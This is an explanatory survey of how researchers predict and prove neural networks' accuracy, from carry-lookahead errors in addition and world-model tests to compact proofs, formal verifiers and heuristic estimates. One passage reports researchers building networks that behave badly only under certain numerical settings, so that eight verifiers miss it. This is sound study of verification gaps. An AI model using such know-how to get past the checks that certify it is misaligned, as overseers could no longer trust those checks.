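A certifier who can't single out one explanation of a network can still test whether an explanation predicts the network's mistakes. The certifier uses the proposed rules to work out which inputs the network will get wrong, and records them before running it. This test matters most for out-of-distribution inputs, which were rare or absent in training. A useful forecast should also beat a simple one, such as "longer sums are harder" for a network that does addition.

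### One digit of lookahead

The clearest successful prediction concerns carrying in addition. People add from right to left, so they know about a carry before they need it. A language model that writes one digit at a time from the left must choose the first digit before working through the columns to its right, even though a carry from the far right may change it. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue that models look only one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit, a model adds the hundreds column and checks whether the tens column will produce a carry, but does not check the units.

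In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. A carry from the units could raise this to 14, but either way the tens column passes a 1 to the hundreds. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. They pass on nothing unless the units produce a carry, in which case they reach 10 and pass on a 1. The first digit could be 3 or 4, and a model that ignores 7 + 5 has to guess. (The answer is 402.)

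In a sum of two numbers, only a tens column that adds up to exactly 9 is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums of each kind and measured how often three models got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Units carry, but tens do not | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
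| Only the tens carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |

Most of the errors occur where the rule predicts, but the models are more accurate than they would be if they followed only the rule. A model that ignored the units couldn't distinguish the last two rows. If it guessed "carry" 94% of the time, it would get 94% of the last row right and only 6% of the row above, so the two accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, so all three models must make some use of the units.

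With more numbers, carries can be larger and more columns are ambiguous. Four units digits can pass on as much as 3, so a tens column whose total ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the carry open. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the 2 carried from the units raises this to 30, so the tens pass on 3 instead of 2. With k numbers, for k up to ten, the largest carry is k − 1. If the digits are random, k − 1 of the ten possible last digits are ambiguous, and a model that tosses a coin in those cases has an accuracy of

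1 − (k − 1)/20

This gives 95% for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues get slightly different figures (97.4%, 87.8% and 55.5%) because they count every possible column total as equally likely. With two random digits, a total of 9 is actually ten times as likely as a total of 0. Baeumel and colleagues report that Mistral and Gemma-2 follow their curve closely but fall below it for eight or more numbers.

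They describe the curve as an upper bound, but Gemma-2-9B got the first digit right in 98.8% of ordinary two-number sums. Most of the predicted decline also comes from assuming that the model guesses at random when it can't determine the carry. With four numbers, a tens total ending in 7 produces an extra carry only if the units column carries a 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that always chose the more likely carry would be right about 95% of the time with four numbers and 93% with ten, even with only one column of lookahead. So limited lookahead explains where the errors begin, but accuracy would fall steeply only if the models also guessed badly.

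An experiment on Gemma-2-9B provides some evidence for the mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues took the neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* had assigned to the tens column and copied their activations from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. The probability of the original first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of 6 rose by 48.8, so these neurons transmit the carry from the tens column to the hundreds column.

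Llama 3 writes three digits as one token, and the 8B model got at least 99% of first digits right on all five kinds of sum. The researchers then used six-digit numbers, whose answers take two tokens, so that a model would have to look ahead. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right 79% of the time when there was no carry, 67% when the hundreds column carried, and 48% when the carry began in the tens column. The rule predicts the drop to 48%, but it doesn't explain why a carry from the hundreds column lowers accuracy by 12 points.

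These models all date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without writing out their working. Current models can work out the columns before answering, so the same forecast may fail for them.

### Why a list of rules doesn't locate the errors

The lookahead rule identifies one piece of information that the model lacks. Nikankin and colleagues had a much longer list of rules and less success in explaining errors. They tested two possible reasons for the errors, using 50 arithmetic prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly.

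Researchers tested two possible reasons why the model failed on some prompts. The first was that too few heuristics applied to those prompts, but the failed prompts had more associated heuristic neurons on average. The second was that the heuristics gave the right answer too little support. The researchers added up the heuristic neurons' contributions to the right answer's logit, and the total was slightly higher on average for the prompts the model got right. This weakly supports the second reason, but the difference is too small for a certifier to use to sort prompts in advance. The calculation also used each neuron's actual activation on the prompt, so the researchers had to run the model first.

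The answer depends on the right answer's lead over each rival. Leaving aside what the rest of the network adds, the lead on input x is

lead(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) × [vᵢ(right) − vᵢ(rival)]

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the amount that the neuron adds to a logit per unit of activation. Counting the rules leaves out all of these amounts, and adding up the support for the right answer leaves out the rival. Suppose the rules give 9 points to the right answer and 7 to its best rival on one sum, and 10 and 10.5 on another. The second sum has both more support and the wrong answer.

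The labels don't determine the activations either, because some neurons miss many of the inputs that their rules cover. Suppose 20 rules each add one point to the right answer, each fails to respond on 10% of the inputs it should cover, and the model errs when five or more fail together. If the failures are independent, the model gets 4.3% of sums wrong, but this calculation gives every sum the same 4.3% chance of error. To predict which sums the model gets wrong, a certifier would have to know exactly which inputs each neuron misses, which in practice means running the network.

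A list of rules is more useful when the certifier can find inputs on which many of the rules lose the same information, such as sums where a carry starts two columns away. A formula for each part's contribution also helps, as it did in identifying pairs on opposite sides of a circle in modular addition.

### Equal test scores, different rules

A test set can also fail to show which rule a network has learned. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020, after finding that models with equal scores on ordinary test data could behave very differently under new conditions.

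Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) studied this problem in 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in (()). Every false string had unequal numbers and was improperly nested. A network could therefore succeed by either counting brackets or checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

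The researchers then tested strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. These strings are true under a rule that only counts parentheses but false under one that checks nesting. Sixty-six networks classified every such string as true, and 28 classified at least 90% of them as false. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could shift the percentage classified as false by more than 90 points.

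Eighteen one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed the rule that a string is true if its first bracket is an opening one, which nobody had designed into the task. This rule gets half of the ordinary false strings wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it for familiar inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a circuit left over from early training, which later parts suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. A researcher who listed only the rules that affected answers on familiar strings would probably have missed this one.

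Next, the team tried to predict each network's behaviour from its attention on familiar strings. Some heads treated a position differently if the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones, which is a sign of bad nesting. The team predicted that a network with such a head would call most of the new strings false. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this was true of 96% of those with such a head (precision), and the method identified 68% of all the networks that called most of the new strings false (recall). A similar method for 79 networks that turned statements into questions had 76% precision and 85% recall.

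The team found that attention patterns improved predictions beyond what the training settings alone could provide. This matters because high precision would be easy to achieve if nearly all the deeper networks behaved this way. The networks' internals therefore help predict a broad tendency, but not which strings a network will get wrong.

The predictive heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. Networks with the most common type of predictive head rejected more of the badly nested strings when their attention was flattened, so these heads had made the networks less likely to follow the rule whose use the heads predicted. A certifier could still use such a correlation, but only with many comparable networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, and nobody has hundreds of separately trained copies of a frontier model.

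Flattening attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. A part that seems dispensable in an ordinary ablation test may therefore be essential when the inputs change.

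Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which features that caused a model's answers on familiar inputs predicted its errors on new inputs better than features that didn't. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead measures how stable a model's circuit is across different parts of a task. The circuit found can change with the search settings, so this measure would need the uniqueness checks described earlier. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for interpretability.

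### Testing for the general rule from outside

A tester can also look for a general rule through behaviour alone, but the usual test, whether the next move is legal, is weak. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and introduces two stricter tests.

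Both tests compare whole sequences of moves. A model that has learned the map correctly should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same place, and if the routes lead to different places, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through it. Each transformer predicted the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

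They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The last two columns give the share of routes that remained valid when this happened on 10% and 75% of turns.

| Training routes | Same-place score | Different-place score (recall) | 10% detours | 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
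| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and nearly all their next turns were legal. The stricter tests revealed a weakness that these figures did not show, and the random-walk model, which scored best on those tests, was also the most robust. This is encouraging but limited evidence, from only three models, that the scores can predict failures.

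Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. The one trained on synthetic games did well on both measures and played near-perfect games despite detours, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Studies of Othello-GPT, which learned from random games, suggest that a model can perform as well as the first while relying heavily on local rules.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits well even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law should learn this task easily, since the law determines both the orbits and the forces. The researchers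 fitted formulas to the force predictions and got laws that did not resemble Newton's and that changed with the sample of solar systems.

The general version of the test assigns outputs to the states of a supposed world, such as Othello boards, and trains the model on a few examples. It then measures

R = P(same output | same state)

D = 1 − P(same output | different states)

A model that gives every input the same output has R = 1 but D = 0, so a tester needs both measures. In Othello, the models tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task. These results are good evidence about how a model adapts to extra training, but weaker evidence about a model whose weights stay fixed, because the extra training might fail to use knowledge the model already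 has.

### An accurate map and illegal turns

In a September 2026 reply to the street-map result, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the large random-walk model. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. They also injected the signal for an intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which signal grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the signal for the correct next intersection.

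The model packs the signals for 4,516 intersections into far fewer dimensions, so they partly overlap. On a familiar ride, the signal for the taxi's true position is the strongest. When the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, that signal weakens, and another intersection's signal can exceed it. The model may then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection instead of at the taxi's true position. Such positions, at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination, made up 0.1% of familiar positions but 5.4% of positions in a test with longer trips.

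Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct signal after every move. In the test with longer trips, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the same-place score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Weak position signals therefore explain some of the errors, but many detours still failed.

They also found that the same-place score partly measures how hard the continuations are. The model had located both routes at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model has a bad map. The taxi still makes illegal turns, but a certifier can use the distinction between a bad map and hard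 continuations to decide which rides to test.

However, the later team explained the model's failures only after Vafa and colleagues had shown them. A better test of forecasting is to compare how well internal and behavioural measures predict success on detours across several models, using figures that Beckmann and colleagues report.

| Model | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Long trips without an illegal turn | Success on detours |
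| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, extra objective | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

Both measures rank the five models correctly. But the last three have almost the same score on the internal measure, which gives little indication that the large model's success rate on detours will be 14 percentage points lower than the small one's. The behavioural measure shows a clearer gap. In this comparison, testing the models on one difficult task predicted their performance on another at least as well as analysing their internals did. The internal analysis was better at explaining why the failures happened.

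### When overlap protects against errors

Overlapping rules can also reduce errors, because different rules may fail on different inputs. Suppose three rules vote between two answers, and each is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. On a new kind of input where each rule is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote with independent errors is wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than using a single rule.

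Overlap between rules helps only if they fail on different inputs and each is still right more than half the time. A certifier can check both conditions by recording each rule's errors on a sample of the new inputs. If errors are too rare to measure this way, their frequency has to be estimated. Two independent rules that each fail on 10% of inputs should fail together on about 1%. If two rules with those error rates fail together much more often, they share a weakness.

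The circles in modular addition come close to meeting these conditions, since circles with different frequencies are weakest on different pairs. Lookahead in ordinary addition meets them poorly. If all the rules for the first digit contain little information about the units digit, adding more such rules won't reveal a carry that starts there.

The taxi model shows a different benefit of overlap. Its signals overlap most for intersections with the same legal turns, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. This overlap makes it possible for the model to confuse two such intersections, but its next turn is usually still legal, and it can correct its position from the signals at earlier steps. The protection ends when the true signal becomes very weak. In one group of failures, the model placed the taxi at an intersection that typically shared only a third of its legal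 turns with the true one.

### Consistency in current models

Current models are far more capable than those in these experiments, but they still fail unpredictably on easy questions. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants.

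Independent errors alone would cause some of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. But the five best models scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for succeeding at least once in several tries. They could answer the questions but sometimes didn't, much as the taxi model had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on it.

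These behavioural results don't show whether overlapping heuristics cause the errors, but they do allow a rough forecast. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. So a tester could expect more trouble from a question about a picture than from one about a sentence, but would still have to run the variants to find out which ones the model gets wrong.

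## Proving a bound on a network's accuracy

When there are too many inputs to run them all, a proof has to work from the network's weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that knowing how a network works can make such a proof much shorter.

Their proofs have two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all,

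C(weights) ≤ accuracy

If the program outputs 0.95 for a network, that network gets at least 95% of its inputs right. A certifier has to check the argument only once and can then run the program on other networks of the same design. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

Two ways of proving a bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. A program that always outputs 0 gives a true but useless bound, which researchers call vacuous. A brute-force program runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy.

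### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Given 12, 50, 7 and 31, for example, a network should output 50. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

Each network had one attention head and no MLP. The head paid more attention to larger numbers and copied what it attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so a 50 got far more attention than a 31. Near ties were harder to separate. If the input was 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head gave about 53% of its attention to the 50 and split the rest among the three 49s.

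The researchers used this mechanism to write shorter proofs. The bounds here are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof works because attention takes a weighted average. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, it checks sequences made only of 50, 31 and 12, and sequences made only of 50, 31 and 7. If the network gets all of those right, it will also be right when 12 and 7 appear together. The program therefore needs to consider only combinations of three values (the largest number, the last number and one other). There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these combinations. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

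The sub-cubic proof avoids checking even these combinations by finding the worst effect that each part of the network could have and adding these effects together, although they may come from different inputs. For example, the right answer's lead might be the sum of contributions from two parts of the network, which are 5 and 1 on some inputs and 1 and 5 on the rest. The lead is always 6, but adding the lowest contribution from each part gives only 2.

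A prover who understands the network can recover some of this loss. If the second part depends mainly on the group, the prover can add the second part's average for each group to the first part before looking for the minimum. In the example, this gives the correct lead of 6. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9%. The proof also counts the network as wrong whenever another number is too close to the largest, which lowers the bound further.

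### Assuming the worst about what is left

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation", which replaces the unexplained parts of the network with the values that would most reduce its accuracy. If the network still gives the right answer, it will do so whatever those parts actually compute. An ordinary ablation test is weaker, because a circuit can pass it when the chosen replacement happens to be harmless.

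Unexplained dimensions measure how many numbers have to be looked up in a proof because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into three 64 × 64 tables and two small tables for position, or about 12,800 numbers.

The saving in computation grows quickly with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

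A bound of 95.31% on the original task leaves about 787,000 inputs uncertified, while the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average. The networks therefore get most of the uncertified inputs right, but the proof can't cover them. Because the program checks inputs in groups, a certifier could limit the certificate to the groups that passed and have a guarantee for every input in them.

### Small errors that add up

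Once researchers have described a network's main pattern, the rest often looks like noise. If 100 unexplained terms each have a size of 0.1, they could add up to 10 in the worst case. If their signs are random and independent, their sum will typically be about 1 (√100 × 0.1), because the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. If the correct answer's score leads by 3 before these terms are added, it will usually still lead afterward, but a proof that assumes the worst case can't show this.

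One of the shortcuts that Gross and colleagues tried failed because of what they call compounding structureless error. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the rest hardly mattered. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

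Multiplying out the matrices can avoid the assumption that small errors build up, but it makes the proof longer. Many networks may have no short explanation of why these errors don't build up. One alternative is a heuristic estimate, which assumes typical errors and gives up certainty.

### Why overlapping rules are hard to bound

A bag of heuristics is especially vulnerable to this problem. Each neuron's label only roughly predicts how much the neuron contributes to the right answer's lead. Even if each of the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues kept for an arithmetic operation had an effect within 0.01 logits of its label's prediction, the total error could reach 32 logits. If the errors were independent, the total would typically be about 0.6 logits.

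Inputs that a rule misses cause a similar difficulty. In the earlier example of 20 rules that each fail on 10% of inputs, a model that errs when five or more rules fail on the same input is wrong on 4.3% of inputs if the failures are independent. But a prover who knows only the failure rates can't assume independence. There are two failures per input on average, and each error requires at least five, so as many as 40% of inputs could be wrong, and the best provable accuracy is 60%.

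To improve that bound, the prover must find out which rules fail together. Twenty rules can succeed or fail in about a million combinations (2²⁰), and each further rule doubles the number. Running the network on every input would also show this, but that is brute force again. So the prover must accept a long proof or a loose bound.

The difficulty comes from irregular differences between the rules, not from overlap alone. If all 20 rules were exact copies, they would fail on the same inputs, and checking one would be enough. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, the neurons' unwanted terms cancel, so the prover only has to bound how far the real neurons depart from one formula. Those departures can still add up, but they may be much smaller than the terms that cancel.

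None of the compact-proof studies described here covers a language model's arithmetic, so the argument about arithmetic circuits is still an extrapolation from simple cases. It matters mainly for numbers with too many digits to check every input.

### One check for 14,400 pairs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a regular structure of this kind to prove bounds on accuracy. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such networks multiply matrices or detect cosets.

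Wu and colleagues found that both accounts had left out how the neurons fit together. In one common type of circuit, the weights use five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation only rearranges them. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors has its own neuron, or a set of neurons that acts as one. Changing the input changes which neurons have which roles, but the set of roles stays the same.

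In an idealised network with exactly this structure, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer's lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, and one run of the network is enough to measure it. For each pair, the program then calculates the most that the real network's deviations could reduce the lead, and certifies the pair if the lead is larger than this reduction.

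The real networks averaged 100% accuracy. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100, and it took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was 0% for roughly half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many lacked some of the 25 neurons or broke the pattern in another way. Among the 55 networks without such defects, the average bound was 91.7%.

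Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on the coset explanation, and it gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, even though all 100 networks had the coset property in their individual neurons. They then repeated the intervention tests that earlier researchers had used to check the coset explanation, this time on a network where it could not be right. The results again pointed toward the coset explanation. Trying to prove a bound therefore revealed a gap in the explanation that the intervention tests had not.

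However, a poor bound is weaker evidence than a good one. A certifier can rely on a bound of 95%, but a bound of 0% could mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the proof was poorly constructed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may have made unnecessarily harsh assumptions.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The networks Gross and colleagues studied had attention heads, the easier part of a transformer, but no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method, which averages two points on a circle and then doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running every input, and Yip and colleagues wanted to prove it without doing so.

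They sorted the neurons by frequency and measured the phase φ of each one's input wave. The phase of its output wave was almost exactly 2φ, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. This matches a standard method for estimating the area under a curve, which is to fill it with narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron acts as one rectangle, and together they approximate

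∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is highest at the correct answer. With this interpretation, a large set of overlapping neurons becomes a single calculation whose error a prover can bound.

Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear half, which they handle separately, and an absolute-value half. In the absolute-value half, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so the gap between the curve and the top of a rectangle is at most twice the horizontal distance from where they meet. Adding up the largest possible errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The resulting bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it holds for every input.

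| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These errors are relative to the size of the integral, so any limit below 100% gives some information. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes that all the small errors have the same sign, but in practice too much area in one place partly cancels too little in another. Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate this cancellation without a lot of computation.

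The table also doesn't give a bound on accuracy. A prover would still have to show that the remaining errors are smaller than the right answer's lead on every pair, including the nearly opposite pairs on which the Pizza is weak. A second, weaker wave in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, partly corrects this weakness. With this correction, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. A proof of accuracy would therefore also have to cover the second wave.

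Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. These 100 networks used 358 main frequencies in total, and the rectangle method was accurate for 82% of those frequencies.

### Attempts on language models

People had to design each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026) describes a way to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations of many layers as sums of shared features. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time, using

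error after layer l ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify an error. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.3 after two layers, 1.5 after four and about 102 after ten.

Part of the new error comes directly from overlap. If one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the largest feature made up only 30% of a neuron's total input on average, so such interactions were normal.

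Adding a penalty on interactions when training the crosscoder raised that share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in the layer tested, compared with 10% without a penalty. The penalty changes only the description of the model, not the model's weights. With the stronger penalty, the description of that layer recovered only half as much performance as before. The method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

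Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs highly as a test of explanations because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. They also say nobody knows how to scale the method to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

Some researchers prove more limited claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) extends findings about a single input to all inputs within a bounded distance of it. For example, it can certify that one attention head attends to the subject of a sentence while another attends to the verb. It finds the worst case for each head separately and combines them. The result is valid but can be too pessimistic when one change affects both heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) cites a method for finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. A guarantee about a circuit or an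 attention pattern can support a claim about mechanism, but a certifier needs a further argument to draw conclusions about the whole model's accuracy.

### Standard verifiers

Most formal verification of neural networks doesn't use an explanation of how the network works. A standard verifier takes a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and tries to prove that

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

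*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, which tests a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The network takes five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and chooses one of five advisories. One required property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer much.

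Many verifiers use bound propagation, which bounds the values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so simple bound propagation gives an output range of 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two neurons can't both be active. The method doesn't account for the dependence between the neurons, and neither does a compact proof that takes the worst case for each part separately.

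Case-splitting recovers the dependence between the two ReLUs. The second ReLU is 0 if x is at least 0, and the first is 0 if x is below 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. With n undecided neurons, there may be 2ⁿ cases, although verifiers can often settle many of them together using bounds that are quick to compute. The general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so probably no method is always fast.

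Researchers have tested several verifiers on a network for recognising handwritten digits that has about 4,800 neurons. A single MLP layer of Llama3-8B has nearly three times as many. Since 2020, verifier developers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Cordeiro and colleagues name αβ-CROWN and Marabou among the best performers.

Standard verifiers work even on networks whose mechanism no one has found. But proving local robustness for 100 images doesn't cover other images, whereas the proofs of Gross and colleagues bound accuracy over the whole set of inputs. Robustness also doesn't establish that an answer is right, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout the region around an image.

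A verifier also needs a formal specification. This is simple for addition, where the right answer is a + b, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a good answer to most questions people ask a language model. The inputs can be hard to specify too. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise definition of the data a network will receive in use, so verifiers commonly check only small regions around known examples.

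The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, can't refer to hidden neurons, so a certifier can't use it to state that a network adds by carrying. It also can't directly compare two networks. A robustness property for images that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

### When the deployed network differs from the proof

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact real numbers and still be wrong about the deployed network, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In standard double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The order may differ between chips and software libraries,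 or on the same machine when it processes more inputs at once.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved normally in some computing environments and badly in others, then tested eight verifiers on them. All eight failed to detect the bad behaviour in at least two of the networks. One of those networks had an accuracy of 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. With a different network, processing ten images at a time instead of one caused the same drop in one environment.

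Because the researchers sabotaged these networks, the results don't show how often an ordinary verified network would fail. However, Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes a property a verifier has proved for the real-number version of a network and searches for inputs on which the floating-point version violates it. The danger is greatest when the network scores the right answer only slightly above another, since a small rounding error can then change its answer. Compact proofs have the same gap between real-number and floating-point arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues left to future work.

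Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if the computation always runs in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the same precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes it possible to limit the rounding error in advance. A certificate must therefore specify the hardware, software and numerical settings as well as the weights, and a developer who changes any of them may need a new proof.

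## Estimating behaviour where proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes calculating a best estimate from a network's weights when a proven bound would be too loose to be useful. The Center calls this estimate, which lacks the certainty of a proof, a heuristic explanation. The analyst assumes that the network's parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate.

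For example, we can estimate that one tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. The Center also made a heuristic estimate of the accuracy of the network that Gross and colleagues studied, which picks the largest of several numbers. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, because the Center approximated the small leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case.

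### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the default assumption behind most of these estimates. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

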